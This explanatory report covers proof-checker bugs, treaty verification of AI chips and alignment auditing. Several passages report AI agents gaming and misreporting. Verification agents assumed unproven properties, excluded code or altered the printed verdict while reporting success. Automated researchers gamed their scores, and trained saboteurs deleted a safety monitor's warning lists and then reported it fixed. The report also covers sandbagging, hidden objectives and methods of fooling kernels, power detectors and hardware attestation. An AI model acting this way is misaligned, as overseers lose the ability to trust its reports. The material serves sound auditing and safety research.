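The obvious defence against a bug in one kernel is to check the proof with a second. Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results* explains that programmers have written versions of Lean's kernel in several languages, and that a bug in one is unlikely to be in another. A Lean (2026) overview from June mentions the Kernel Arena, a website where anyone can submit a kernel. When two kernels disagree about a proof, at least one has a bug that its developers can look for.

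The Collatz disproof showed the limits of this defence, because it also passed a week-old version of nanoda. Nanoda checked the parameter that the official kernel had missed, but it had an unrelated bug. When an expression extracted a field from a record, nanoda did not verify the name of the record's type. Kumar's proof exploited both bugs by placing an expression that nanoda wrongly accepted in the one spot that the official kernel never inspected. A third kernel, lean4lean, shared the official kernel's bug because its author had copied that part of the design.

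Someone had reported the nanoda bug a week before the Lean bug became known, and nanoda's developer had already fixed it. Kumar believes the timing was a coincidence but cannot rule out that the AI had seen the report. Joachim Breitner, who reviewed the fix, suggested that both bugs surfaced at about the same time because models had become strong enough to find them. De Moura concludes that checking with an independent kernel still works, since the disproof needed two different bugs, but that users must keep both kernels up to date.

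A second kernel protects better against honest mistakes than against deliberate attacks. Suppose an honest author's mistake has a one-in-a-thousand chance of slipping past any given kernel. If two kernels have unrelated bugs, the chance that it slips past both is about one in a million. But a capable searcher trying to get a false proof accepted looks for a bug in each kernel and then writes a proof that triggers both, which Lean's release notes for 28 July 2026 warn is possible. If each bug takes a month to find, the second kernel adds a month of work, plus the work of fitting both exploits into one proof. That is useful, but much less than the thousandfold improvement against honest mistakes.

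Kernels can also share a bug. The proof that exploited the faulty test for propositions also got past nanoda, although the Lean team believes lean4lean would have rejected it. In the Collatz case, lean4lean had the same bug as the official kernel. Different authors may misread the same subtle rule, or one may follow the other's code.

Auditors gain an advantage over time, because a published proof doesn't change while the kernels keep improving. Anyone can run an old proof through a newer kernel, and a proof that exploited an unknown bug would fail once somebody had fixed that bug. This is reassuring for a theorem, which people will still care about in ten years, but it helps much less if the proof concerns software that a company installs on the day the kernel approves it.

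A better defence is to prove that a kernel is correct. As *Lean4Lean* (2024) explains, Lean is designed for both programming and proving, so people can use Lean to verify a kernel written in Lean. In August, the proof for lean4lean was unfinished and did not yet cover the part that contained the Collatz bug. De Moura says that trying to complete that part would have exposed the bug. By November, con-leche and con-ron had proofs of correctness, so an attacker could have fooled them only by finding a flaw in something those proofs assume. By Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, those assumptions include one at least slightly stronger than the logic that the kernel checks.

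Even a perfect kernel doesn't help if a proof's author persuades the reader to trust something else. Lean has an option called `native_decide`, which saves time by running compiled code and accepting the result as fact. Trail of Bits' *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* describes a bug the security company found while using GPT-5.6. The logical definition of a function for extracting part of a string returned an empty string in one extreme case, but the compiled version returned the whole string. Lean could therefore prove that the same text was both empty and not empty, and from this contradiction the company derived Fermat's Last Theorem in a few lines. The kernel was not at fault, and the trick adds an extra axiom to the list that Lean prints for each theorem, which is one reason it mattered that the Riemann proof used only the standard three.

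Other parts of the trusted base are easy to overlook. According to Lean's release notes for 21 August 2026, older versions of GMP, a widely used library for arithmetic with large numbers, had bugs that could make Lean produce incorrect results.

### Proving the wrong thing

A kernel checks that a proof establishes a statement, but not that the statement is the one people care about. Buzzard gives a two-line version of Fermat's Last Theorem that looks right but is false. The claim is that *a*^*n* + *b*^*n* never equals *c*^*n* for natural numbers when *n* is at least 3, but Lean counts zero as a natural number, and 0 + 0 = 0. An expert would notice this quickly. Even if nobody did, the mistake would come to light when somebody tried to prove the statement, because a false statement has no valid proof.

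A mistake that makes the theorem easier to prove is more dangerous, because the checker still accepts the proof. Such a mistake can also be very hard to spot. In the autumn, the company Axiom announced a formal proof of the classification of finite simple groups, which lists the basic building blocks of all finite symmetries. About 5,600 lines of AI-generated definitions determine what the theorem says, and Buzzard had not met anyone who claimed to have checked all the important ones carefully. He thinks the best evidence for the statement is that Axiom's system proved it. A successful proof is good evidence against errors that would make the statement false, but not against errors that would make it weaker.

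Sometimes the statement is correct but covers less than readers assume. In October, OpenAI released 722 mathematics papers, many of them with Lean code. According to the Xena Project post, for around 38 of the 290 theorems with code, the code does not state the paper's main result. One paper claims to prove Lech's multiplicity conjecture, open since 1960, but its code proves only a corollary. OpenAI never claimed that the code covered every main result, but a reader could easily have assumed it did. Mathematicians also disagree about whether OpenAI's proof on the Navier-Stokes equations, which describe fluid flow, answers the original prize question. Lean can show that the proof is valid but cannot settle that dispute.

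In software, this written statement of what a program should do is called its specification. A team of ten AI agents built and verified lean-zip, a library that compresses files. One of the main theorems they proved is that if you compress any data smaller than a gigabyte and then decompress the result, you get the original data back. Two functions that returned their input unchanged would also satisfy this theorem, so the agents' other proofs, which cover the compression format and its checksums, matter a great deal.

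*Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug*, by kirancodes, describes having Claude test the library over a weekend. The author first removed all the theorems and documentation, in case Claude gave up when it learned that the code was verified. Claude mainly used fuzzing, which means feeding a program huge numbers of unusual inputs until something breaks. After more than 105 million runs, it had found no memory errors in the verified code, but two bugs elsewhere.

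The first was in the part of lean-zip that reads archive headers, which the agents had not proved anything about. A header gives the size of the data that follows, and the code used that number without checking it. A 156-byte file whose header gave a size of several exabytes made the program run out of memory and crash. The ordinary unzip program checks the size in the header against the size of the file.

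The second was in Lean's runtime, the code that every Lean program relies on while it runs. To store *n* bytes, the runtime reserved 24 + *n* bytes of memory. If *n* was the largest number that fits in 64 bits, the sum exceeded that limit and wrapped round to 23. The runtime then reserved only 23 bytes but let the program write far more. Every proof about lean-zip had assumed that the runtime was correct.

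Security protocols have the same problem with specifications. *The Prover Is the Judge* (Philipp, 2026) describes AI agents that wrote encryption and networking software and used a verification tool to prove all 49,280 required properties. But in the code for SSH, the remote-login protocol, an agent had swapped two fields in the formula for the encryption keys. No property covered their order, so the mistake appeared only when the program failed to exchange encrypted data with OpenSSH. For most of the protocols and newer encryption methods, the agents had proved only that the program would not crash or misuse memory, not that it computed the right answer.

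Philipp also caught an agent cheating. When it could not prove some properties, it told the tool to assume they were true and reported success. After he forbade this, it excluded parts of the code from the proof instead. He still estimates that the method needed 20 to 40 times less human supervision than comparable work by hand. The estimate is based on one comparison, in which a junior developer spent about six weeks on a task that took roughly six hours to supervise.

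### Verified checkers for untrusted solvers

Many verification tools do not have a small kernel like Lean's. They turn a question about a program into a large set of constraints and pass it to a solver, a program that searches for a way to satisfy them all. If the solver finds a solution, anybody can check it. If it returns "unsatisfiable", which may mean that no attack exists, there is no solution to check, and the user has to trust hundreds of thousands of lines of code that are known to contain bugs.

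Solvers can provide a certificate for this answer too. Philipp (2026), in *Zero-Trust Formal Methods*, gives an example with two unknowns, *x* and *y*, each either true or false, and four constraints:

1. *x* or *y* is true.
2. *x* is true or *y* is false.
3. *x* is false or *y* is true.
4. *x* is false or *y* is false.

If *x* is false, constraint 1 makes *y* true, which violates constraint 2. So *x* must be true, but then constraint 3 makes *y* true, which violates constraint 4, so no solution exists. A certificate lists steps like these and names, in order, the constraints each one uses. The checker follows the list without searching, so it can be simple enough to verify.

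Philipp had AI agents, mostly Claude Opus 5.5, write such checkers and the proofs that they are sound. A human decided what to build and reviewed the specifications, but no human reviewed the code or the proofs. Nearly every kind of certificate had two checkers, written by separate agents and verified with different tools. Once a specification had passed review, the system blocked the agents implementing it from changing it. The checkers accepted certificates for all 3,726 solver answers in the main test, and checking took about as long as the original verification. The test used only the project's own code, so other programs may produce answers that the checkers cannot handle.

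The project found defects in three existing proof checkers and five solvers. Four of the solvers, including the widely used z3, sometimes answered "unsatisfiable" when a solution existed. The fifth produced valid proofs, but of a different problem from the one in its input. The defects in the proof checkers are perhaps more worrying, since people use checkers because they do not trust solvers.

The agents' own work also had serious gaps, even though it had passed their tests. In one test, two of a checker's commands were deliberately swapped so that it printed "verified" whenever it rejected a certificate. The verification tool still approved the altered version, because at that stage the proof covered the checker's reasoning but not the message it printed. Another component failed four of six independent reviews, while the agents' validator reported complete success every time. In the fourth,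 a reviewer constructed a false claim, and the whole system certified it.

Philipp then attacked the system with a fixed list of planted defects. The verified checkers rejected every false certificate. The tools that policed the agents did worse, at first accepting all seven tests that tested nothing. An AI agent he had told to attack the system changed the function that prints the verdict, then reported that it had created nothing.

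He fixed these gaps and ran the same attacks again. One attack on the list, which he did not build, is a backdoor that the specification permits. It has no automatic defence, because the proofs would all be valid and every checker would accept them. Only a person who read the specification and noticed what it did not forbid could stop the attack.

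## Agreements to limit AI development: checking chips, computing power and data centres

Researchers have proposed international agreements that would limit how much computing power anyone may use to train an AI model. Computing power is a rough guide to how capable a model will be, and it comes from specialised chips that inspectors can count. Whether states sign may depend on whether they can check each other's compliance, as Harack, Trager and colleagues (2025) point out in *Verification for International AI Governance*, which analyses several possible agreements under deliberately pessimistic assumptions. A government that suspects another country of secretly training a powerful model can't check this independently, as anyone with a large enough computer can check a formal proof, because the evidence is in machines that the other country controls.

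In *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?*, Shavit (2023) set out an early detailed design in which chips would log their own activity, owners would keep records of each training run, and governments would track every chip from the factory onwards. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, considered the harder case of a well-funded state trying to cheat. They concluded that most of the technology was years from ready, but physical access, such as visits by inspectors, could often take its place. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) combines such methods into six layers, so that one can make up for another's weaknesses. Work in 2026 has added estimates of how many chips people can trace and experiments on identifying what a chip is doing.

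### How many missing chips would matter

Suppose an agreement bans training runs of more than 10^26 arithmetic operations. An Nvidia H100 chip running at about 40% of the peak speed that Shavit gives for it performs 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second. Ten thousand of these chips perform 4 × 10^18 a second, so they reach the limit in 2.5 × 10^7 seconds, or about 290 days.

*How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) cites a count by the research group Epoch AI of 20.2 million frontier AI chips worldwide. A register that listed 99.9% of them would still miss about 20,000, enough for two forbidden runs at once. Epoch AI has traced only 15.7 million chips to an owner and identified the buildings that hold only 15% of the total. Koopmanschap and Barten think further work could trace many of the others but would leave around a million unaccounted for. However, Epoch AI used public sources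 and looked only for large sites, whereas an agreement would oblige states to declare their chips, and intelligence agencies could check the declarations.

Some proposals set much lower limits. Four of the eight that Koopmanschap and Barten reviewed would ban training runs above a fixed amount of computing, ranging from 10^24 to 10^27 operations. The table combines the arithmetic above with Koopmanschap and Barten's assessment of how visible a site of each size would be.

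| Limit, in operations | Chips that reach it in 290 days | Visibility of a single site with that many chips |
|---|---|---|
| 10^24 | 100 | Fits in a 12-metre container, with no distinctive exterior |
| 10^25 | 1,000 | Has cooling equipment like that of a hospital or supermarket |
| 10^26 | 10,000 | Satellites can usually find it, unless the owner hides it |
| 10^27 | 100,000 | Difficult to hide, though not impossible |

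A cheating state could spread its chips over many sites. Scher and Thiergart give the example of 100,000 chips in 20 data centres. A state could afford this even if it made the training run 30% more expensive. Each site would draw about 6 megawatts, as much as 5,500 American homes, which is probably too little to stand out. *Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?* (2026) considers hiding chips underwater, although it is unclear whether anyone could build an underwater data centre large enough to train a leading model.

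For this reason, Scher and Thiergart would rather track chips than search for buildings. New chips are relatively easy to track because few companies can make them. One Dutch company, ASML, makes all the machines that print the finest circuits, and three companies make the high-speed memory. Koopmanschap and Barten add that governments could halt production if tracking failed. Chips already sold are harder to track. Inspectors can visit declared data centres, count the chips and install cameras to check that none leave. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) rates physical inspection as usable now, but notes that it takes a lot of labour and cannot be continuous.

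Whistleblowers and interviews can reveal a site that isn't on any list. They work best when many people know the secret, so they may become less useful if AI systems replace the engineers who would have talked.

### Chips for rent

Inspectors can know where every chip is and still not know who is using it. US export controls had this gap for years. In October 2023, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which runs the controls, banned exports of advanced chips to third countries if the chips were "for an entity" headquartered in China. National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) explains that the rule did not expressly cover renting. BIS had already advised that supplying computing capacity as a service fell outside the export rules, according to WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026). Chinese companies could therefore use chips in foreign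 data centres even when they could not import those chips, and Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand became some of the world's largest importers of AI chips.

People found this loophole, and nothing in the published accounts suggests that they needed AI. It was widely known long before BIS acted, as with many legal loopholes that lawmakers leave open. BIS now maintains that its 2023 rule prohibited such rentals all along.

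Under a rule that took effect on 19 November 2026, an exporter needs a licence if it knows that a data centre will give companies based in China and certain other countries access to more than 12 million units of processing performance, according to National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026). The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026) equates this to the maximum computing power of about 750 H100s.

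At the useful speed assumed above, 750 chips would take more than ten years to perform 10^26 operations. But 14 rentals just below the threshold would provide over 10,000 chips. BIS anticipated this and adds together data centres that share computing resources or workloads, though somebody still has to discover the sharing. The rule leaves much of this work to the industry. Exporters must find out whether a foreign data centre checks who owns its customers, and treat a refusal to answer as a warning sign.

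### Reports signed by the hardware

Shavit wanted each chip to keep evidence of what it had done. At random moments, the chip's built-in software would pause the chip's work and copy the model's weights, the numbers that training adjusts, from memory. It would then store a hash of the copy, the same kind of digital fingerprint that Anthropic uses for unpublished software flaws. When inspectors later found the hash, the owner would have to produce the matching weights and a transcript of the training run, including the data and settings. The two sides would check that this training would have produced those weights, using a method that kept the data secret from the inspectors.

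The transcript is a certificate, because producing a genuine one takes a whole training run and checking it should take much less computation. Shavit thought it plausible that nobody could construct a false transcript that led to the same weights, but did not prove it. A capable AI system might be good at searching for such a transcript.

Inspectors could travel less if chips sent in reports themselves. In remote attestation, the hardware signs each report with a secret key it stores, and anyone can confirm the signature with a matching public key. But an owner who extracts the secret key can sign false reports. According to SecurityWeek, researchers from Purdue University and Georgia Tech showed in October 2025 that they could extract such keys from servers with Intel and AMD processors, then use them to undermine the corresponding protection on Nvidia's AI chips. Their equipment cost less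 than $1,000, according to The Hacker News (2025), which adds that two other attacks had become public a few weeks earlier.

Human researchers discovered the attack, which requires physical access to the server. This makes it less dangerous for ordinary cloud customers, whose attackers are usually far from the machine. Under an AI agreement, however, the party that might cheat owns the machine. Shavit had expected owners to be able to defeat attestation and relied on inspectors to notice the damage afterwards. The 2025 attack did not involve opening the processor, so an inspector who examined only the chip might see nothing wrong.

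Signatures also depend on mathematical problems that nobody can solve in a reasonable time. RSA, a widely used system for encryption and signatures, relies on the difficulty of finding the two prime numbers that multiply to give a very large number. Researchers publish factoring records to show how much larger the keys in use are than those people can break. *New record set for cryptographic challenge* (2020) reports that a French and American team factored an 829-bit number in 2020, using tens of thousands of machines to do work that would take a single processor core about 2,700 years.

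That record stood until September 2026, when it was broken twice. Root.cz's *Bolo faktorizované RSA-260, k novému rekordu pomohli GPU a AI agenti* (2026) reports that Eric Lu of the company Cognition factored an 862-bit number using about 4,900 days of graphics-chip time, worth about $414,000. The algorithm was old, but AI coding agents helped Lu adapt and tune existing software for graphics chips, which made the longest stage about ten times cheaper. Later that month, Steve Weis of Anthropic factored an 896-bit number with help from Claude and up to 2,048 graphics chips, according to Freedom Bunker's *Germany Investigates Whether RSA-2048 Has Been Cracked* (2026).

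AI therefore helped people exploit a known method with fewer resources, but did not find a flaw in RSA. Current RSA keys usually have at least 2,048 bits, and breaking a key gets so much harder as its length grows that neither record puts them at risk. The records matter more for hardware that must stay trustworthy for many years, because replacing a key inside a chip may mean replacing the chip.

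AI has also found cryptographic weaknesses itself. Claude Mythos Preview discovered new theoretical vulnerabilities in two algorithms, according to L'Orient Today's *Anthropic’s Claude Mythos puts cryptography to the test*, though neither threatens a system in use. On 30 November, Anthropic published theoretical attacks on ML-KEM and ML-DSA, two schemes meant to withstand quantum computers. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic paper leaves RSA encryption intact as global cybersecurity panic intensifies* (2026) says the attacks would still require an impossibly large quantum computer.

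### Telling training from other work

An inspector can also measure a chip from outside, without trusting anything stored in it. Scher and Thiergart doubted that power consumption alone would reveal what a chip was doing if its owner tried to disguise the work. They thought it might do so if inspectors first got temporary access to the owner's code and recorded the power consumption of permitted work.

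Kimpson (2026), in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, tested a version of this idea. He clamped a sensor to the power supply of one Nvidia H200 chip and recorded 23.4 hours of electric current. The declared work was answering users' requests and sitting idle. He fitted a statistical model to the current from this work, without any examples of training, and used it to flag any five-second stretch that differed too much. Kimpson then hid training in five ways, for instance by alternating it with declared work.

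The detector flagged at least 99.9% of the stretches that contained training. When Kimpson ran it continuously, it caught all 188 episodes of training that alternated with declared work, usually within about three seconds. Classifiers that learn from examples of training have done worse against some unfamiliar disguises. Kimpson cites two other experiments from 2026. In one, detection of certain disguised training fell to 43%. In the other, it fell to between 48% and 88%, although a second test brought it back to at least 98%.

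A dishonest owner could instead tamper with the recording of permitted work. Kimpson set the alarm threshold using 340 stretches of declared work. When he added 18 stretches of training, totalling 90 seconds, the detector missed every stretch of one kind of hidden training. Testing with undisguised training did not expose the problem, because the detector still flagged almost all of it. Whoever controls the chip during the initial recording may therefore be able to blind the detector permanently to such hidden training.

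The detector also raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of declared work. At that rate, 10,000 chips would produce about 27,000 false alarms a day, and inspectors would face the same triage problem as software maintainers. They could reduce the number they investigate by ignoring isolated alarms, since a large training run would set off alarms on many chips at once. The experiment used one chip and a very small model, so nobody knows yet how well the method works in a full data centre.

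*Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes measuring further away from the chip, by recording all the data that passes between a data centre's AI machines and the outside world as evidence for later checks. It does not address machines that the owner never declared.

Another option is to make large training runs impractical, so that inspectors have less to detect. Chips that train a model together must constantly exchange large amounts of data, whereas chips running a trained model to answer questions send out only text. Scher and Thiergart suggest putting chips in groups of perhaps 128, with fast connections inside each group and very slow ones to the outside. Inspectors would check cables and connection speeds, which is much easier than interpreting a chip's activity. The speed limit would need regular review, because researchers keep finding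 ways to train models with less communication.

### Random inspection

Inspectors do not have to out-think a cheat if they choose which chips to examine at random. Suppose the owner of 10,000 declared chips has altered 100 of them so that they no longer log their activity. Each randomly chosen chip has a 99% chance of being unaltered, so the chance that 300 chips are all unaltered is about 0.99^300, or 5%. An inspector who examines 300 chips therefore has about a 95% chance of finding at least one altered chip. A cleverer owner, or one with a better AI system, cannot improve these odds by choosing different chips to alter. The inspector also has an easier task than Anderson's defender, because the inspector can find any altered chip, while the defender had to find the particular bug that the attacker had found.

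The sample size depends on the share of altered chips and hardly at all on the total. If the owner had a million chips and had altered 1% of them, 300 inspections would still be enough. But 300 inspections would have only a 26% chance of finding an altered chip if the owner had altered just 10 of the 10,000, and the inspector would need about 2,600 to reach 95%. The dependence on share somewhat favours the inspector, because a large forbidden run requires many chips.

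An inspection may also fail to reveal what a chip has done. If a share *q* of the chips took part in a forbidden run, and an inspection of such a chip reveals this with probability *v*, then *n* random inspections expose the run with probability

1 − (1 − *qv*)^*n*.

In Shavit's scheme, *v* depends partly on how often the chip saves a copy of the weights. A chip that saves one every ten days on average has a 95% chance of saving at least one in 30 days. If inspectors recognise an altered chip only half the time, the 300 inspections in the example have a 78% chance of succeeding. No number of inspections helps if inspectors can never recognise an altered chip, or if the altered chips are missing from the list they select from.

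A more capable cheat could gain an advantage here by trying to make alterations that leave no trace, keep chips off the list, or predict which chips will be selected. Inspectors can guard against prediction fairly easily by drawing the sample with a method that both sides can verify and neither can control. They also need to check serial numbers so that the owner cannot substitute a compliant chip for the one they selected.

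The number of inspectors required is manageable. Shavit estimated that if there were 10 million fast chips, detecting a run of about 10^25 operations anywhere in the world within 30 days, with 90% probability, would take about 232,000 chip inspections a year. That is the work of 232 inspectors who each check 1,000 chips a year. The International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects nuclear sites, had 280 active inspectors in 2021. There are now twice as many AI chips as Shavit assumed, which would roughly double the work, but detecting a run ten times as large would take only about a tenth as much.

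### Little evidence from AI attackers

Almost nobody has tested whether AI systems can defeat these schemes. People discovered the attack on secure hardware and the rental loophole, and the factoring records come from a mathematical challenge, not an inspection. Kimpson chose his five disguises in advance and did not test an operator who adapts to the detector. An AI agent with a copy of the detector could try thousands of variations in simulation, much as SocioHack's model tried plans against a scoring rule. Any disguise that succeeded would then have to work on real hardware, where each attempt takes time and may leave traces.

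Scher and Thiergart expect highly capable AI to defeat many of the mechanisms they describe. Security planners have treated an operation by 1,000 people with a billion-dollar budget as the most serious kind of threat. A state might assign 100,000 AI systems, each as capable as a human expert, to defeating these mechanisms. The systems might even invent a way to make chips outside the supply chain that governments monitor. Scher and Thiergart think it is probably futile to design a scheme now that would withstand superintelligent AI.

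They also expect AI to help inspectors, for example by strengthening the checks as new attacks appear. Software is easy to update in this way, but replacing protections built into millions of chips may take years. An AI system that guards the scheme might sabotage it if the system's goals conflict with the agreement.

Plans to gather better evidence are at an early stage. *Safety Features for a Centralised AGI Project* (2025) recommends that a US Department of Energy national laboratory develop ways to verify AI treaties, possibly in collaboration with similar efforts abroad. Such a laboratory could give AI agents a working copy of each scheme and have them try to cheat it before any state relied on it. Amodo, in *AI Verification is needed for the US & China*, also argues for building verification tools, and its hardware group hosted the chip in Kimpson's experiment.

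Governments could get some evidence sooner from export controls. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026) proposes video inspections of data centres and audits of how much computing power cloud companies supply to each customer, partly as a trial for later AI agreements. Smugglers and companies that want restricted chips already have strong reasons to evade such checks, and some will presumably use AI to do it.

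## Auditing AI models and AI-written research: human teams and AI auditors

Chip inspections can show roughly how much computing power went into an AI model, but not what the model will do when people use it. Developers mostly judge that from its behaviour in tests. A model can pass these tests while pursuing an aim its developers never intended, much as a corporate spy can do their job well. An alignment audit investigates whether a model has such an aim. To find out how good auditors are, researchers plant an aim in a model and ask people to find it without telling them what it is.

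### Four teams and a planted objective

*Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*, by Marks, Treutlein and colleagues, describes a game of this kind that Anthropic ran in 2025. The planted objective concerned reward models, programs that score a language model's answers during training in place of human judges. Marks and colleagues made up 52 errors that reward models supposedly make, such as preferring recipes that contain chocolate. They trained a version of Claude 3.5 Haiku on invented articles and memos describing these errors, then trained it to exploit 47 of them. It also began to exploit the other five, so it had learned the general objective of doing whatever reward models score highly, even if users would dislike it. Further training taught it to keep this objective secret.

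Four teams then investigated the model.

| Team | Access | How it found the objective | Researcher-hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Weights and training data | Looked inside the model | 1.5 |
| 2 | Weights and training data | Looked inside the model and tricked it into revealing secrets | 31 |
| 3 | Weights and training data, but no sparse autoencoders | Tricked it into revealing secrets, then searched the data | 10 |
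| 4 | Queries only | Did not find it | Over 70 |

A sparse autoencoder splits a model's internal activity into many features, each of which tends to respond to a particular topic. The researcher who solved the game for team 1 gave the model a sentence about an AI with concerning behaviours and checked which features responded. One of those features also responded to the invented documents, which made up one in 10,000 texts in the main training dataset. Team 3 wrote the beginning of the model's reply, ending with words like "I should remember not to mention", and let the model continue. Some continuations mentioned reward models and an Oxford study, which were obvious terms to search for in the data.

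Access to the training data seems to have mattered most. Team 3 succeeded without using the weights, although it was allowed to. Team 4 spent more than 45 times as long as team 1 and identified under 15% of the planted behaviours. It could have solved the game with queries alone, because the model would list all 52 errors if asked about the Oxford study, but the team did not know what to ask. Without the data, it also could not rule out that the developers had trained each odd behaviour separately.

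The game cannot cleanly separate the effects of access and skill, because the teams differed in size and background and all the members of team 4 came from outside Anthropic. Still, sophisticated tools seem to have mattered less than they first appeared to. Marks and colleagues later ran an ordinary text search on the training data, using team 1's sentence as the query, and one of the invented documents ranked 20th. The search, which does not use the audited model, worked because the answer was written explicitly in the data, which may never be the case with real training data. Outside auditors often have only the access that team 4 had.

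### Models that underperform on purpose

Auditors with access to a model's weights can still fail badly. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) describes a game that the UK AI Security Institute ran with partners. Sandbagging means hiding an ability during a test, for example so that a dangerous model appears safe to release. One team prepared five models. Two underperformed on some tests unless the prompt contained a password, and the other three were harmless but had distracting habits, such as overusing double negatives.

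The auditors spent 160 person-hours reading transcripts, trying different prompts and measuring the models' internal activity. They classified one model correctly, missed a sandbagging model and wrongly flagged all three harmless models. With another 80 person-hours and the option of retraining the models, they classified two of the five correctly, compared with an average of 2.5 for coin tosses.

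These auditors did not know how the other team had trained the models, so they lacked the kind of evidence that auditors had used to solve Anthropic's game. The other team had also designed the harmless models to look as if they were sandbagging. Sandbagging that arose by accident might be easier to spot.

Taylor and colleagues were better at removing sandbagging than detecting it. Training a sandbagger on one correct answer to a test question restored its full performance, but the same training also improved some harmless models, so it was unreliable for detection. A developer who only wants to know what a model can do could therefore train every model this way, without identifying the sandbaggers. This may not work as well on a model that sandbags for reasons of its own, since a password is fairly easy to train away.

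### AI auditors

A human team can play an auditing game only once, because afterwards it knows the answer, but researchers can restart AI agents from scratch as often as they like. Anthropic's *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents*, published in July 2025, describes three such agents. One investigated the same model as the four human teams, with tools for searching the training data and looking inside the model. Working alone, it found the objective in 13% of attempts, and often failed because it fixated on an early guess. Running many agents in parallel and pooling their findings raised the rate to 42%. All three human teams with similar access had succeeded. The agents' results may also overstate their ability, because Anthropic used this game to develop them as well as to test them.

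The second agent writes tests for a behaviour that a researcher specifies. In 88% of runs, its tests distinguished models with the behaviour from models without it. The third agent holds hundreds of conversations with a model and looks for anything worrying. It found seven of ten planted behaviours, but a person had to review the many suspicious transcripts it produced.

*AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) compared tools for AI auditors on 56 models. Each model has one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattery or opposition to AI regulation, and was trained not to confess it. An agent based on Claude Haiku 4.5 investigated each model 16 times with each set of tools and made ten guesses per investigation. An investigation counted as a success if any of the ten guesses was right, so in a real audit someone would still have to work out which guess to believe.

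With ordinary chat, the agent succeeded 35.5% of the time. The best tool raised this to 58.0%. It had another model write many varied texts for the audited model to continue outside the usual conversation format. Tools that look inside the model helped less, and one intended to make models more honest lowered the rate to 22.3%. Some tools produced useful evidence that the agent ignored, could not pick out from noise, or failed to turn into a hypothesis.

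The agent's success also depended heavily on how a model had learned its behaviour. With the best tool, the agent succeeded 83% to 87% of the time on models that had learned from documents describing the behaviour. The tool was little help with models that had learned from examples and were then trained not to confess, using the stricter of two methods. Marks and colleagues' model also learned from documents, so it was probably one of the easier kinds to audit.

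The result of a more realistic trial in January 2026 depended on a person. In *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026) trained three versions of Claude to sabotage Anthropic's work and mixed them with two harmless versions. An automated auditor called Petri generated about 2,100 test conversations. In one, a saboteur that had to repair a crashing safety monitor deleted the monitor's lists of warning signs, then reported that the monitor was working again.

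Sam Bowman, who does the same job in Anthropic's real audits, used Petri's results to classify all five models correctly within two hours. Petri's own summary and average scores exposed only one of the three saboteurs. Petri had almost always flagged the sabotage in individual conversations, but this evidence got lost when it summarised thousands of them, because even the harmless versions behaved erratically. Bowman found the evidence by reading the conversations with the highest scores. The AI did nearly all of the searching, but a person had to notice what it had found. This was an easy case, because the saboteurs had not been trained to hide their sabotage.

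A model that can recognise an audit might behave well only during the audit, as Volkswagen's engine software did in emissions tests. In *Measuring and improving coding audit realism with deployment resources*, Kissane, MacDiarmid and Roger (2026) measured how hard it is to tell Petri's audit conversations from real use. Giving the auditor real instructions, tools and code raised its average realism score from 4.6% to 32.8%. In *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (December 2026), the UK AI Security Institute reported that frontier models are getting harder to oversee.

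### AI researchers and their scores

AI systems also do alignment research, which somebody then has to check. Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026), published in April, describes nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6 that worked on a problem in which a weak model trains a stronger one. The weak model stands in for people, and the strong one for a future system that surpasses them. The score is the share of the performance gap that the training recovers:

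(strong model's result − weak model's result) / (strong model's best possible result − weak model's result).

Two human researchers spent seven days refining four known methods and reached 0.23. The agents reached 0.97 after five more days, at a cost of about $18,000. Their best method, developed on chat tasks, also scored 0.94 on mathematics and 0.47 on coding. But it produced no statistically significant improvement when Anthropic tried it on Claude Sonnet 4 with its production training system. Anthropic thinks agents tend to exploit peculiarities of the models and data they work with.

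Some agents also gamed the scoring. One noticed that the most common answer to a mathematics question was usually right, so it told the strong model to pick that answer and ignore the teacher. In a coding task, the strong model had to predict whether a program was correct, and an agent realised it could run the program and read off the result. Anthropic caught and disqualified these entries. The tricks were easy to understand once people looked at the methods, but the company warns that they may not be able to follow what later agents do. It expects evaluation to replace new ideas as the main bottleneck.

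*Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, August) tested whether similar agents could fix ten common faults in small models, including deception, flattery of the user's opinions and leaks of private information. For seven of the faults, 28 experienced safety researchers also proposed fixes, with up to eight hours each. The agents' best method beat the best human proposal on all seven, after an average of 6.4 hours. Giving the agents a human idea to start from did not help.

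This comparison favours the agents because they could try a method, see its score and improve it, whereas the human researchers could not test and revise their ideas. Each winning method was also the best of about 150, so its score is probably partly due to luck. Chen and colleagues conclude more modestly that agents can supply many promising methods for people to refine.

They also confirmed cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts, or 2.4%. In 26 of these, an agent re-ran the same method, hoping to get a better score by chance. Ten involved training data that copied the format of a test, and in eight an agent tried to mislead the model that reviewed proposals. No cheating attempt became a reported result. But these are only the cases that the monitoring caught, and Claude Opus 4.8 both powered the agents and made the final judgement, so it may have missed the same problems in both roles.

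Even honest agents can benefit from a gap in the rules, which is a mild form of reward hacking. Chen and colleagues disqualified any method that significantly damaged a model's general abilities, but their samples were so small that the check could miss a drop of up to 11 to 13 percentage points. All ten winning methods passed, although they all made their models worse at following instructions, five of them by 9.5 to 12 points. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that the check can rule out a collapse but not a smaller loss.

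In a further experiment, Claude Sonnet 5 corrected the same ten faults in an early version of Claude Opus 4.8, a slightly more capable model. After about 60 hours, the corrected model scored 65% on an automated alignment audit, compared with 72% for the version Anthropic released. This result is encouraging for scalable oversight, but the two models were very close in capability, and a weaker overseer may do worse.

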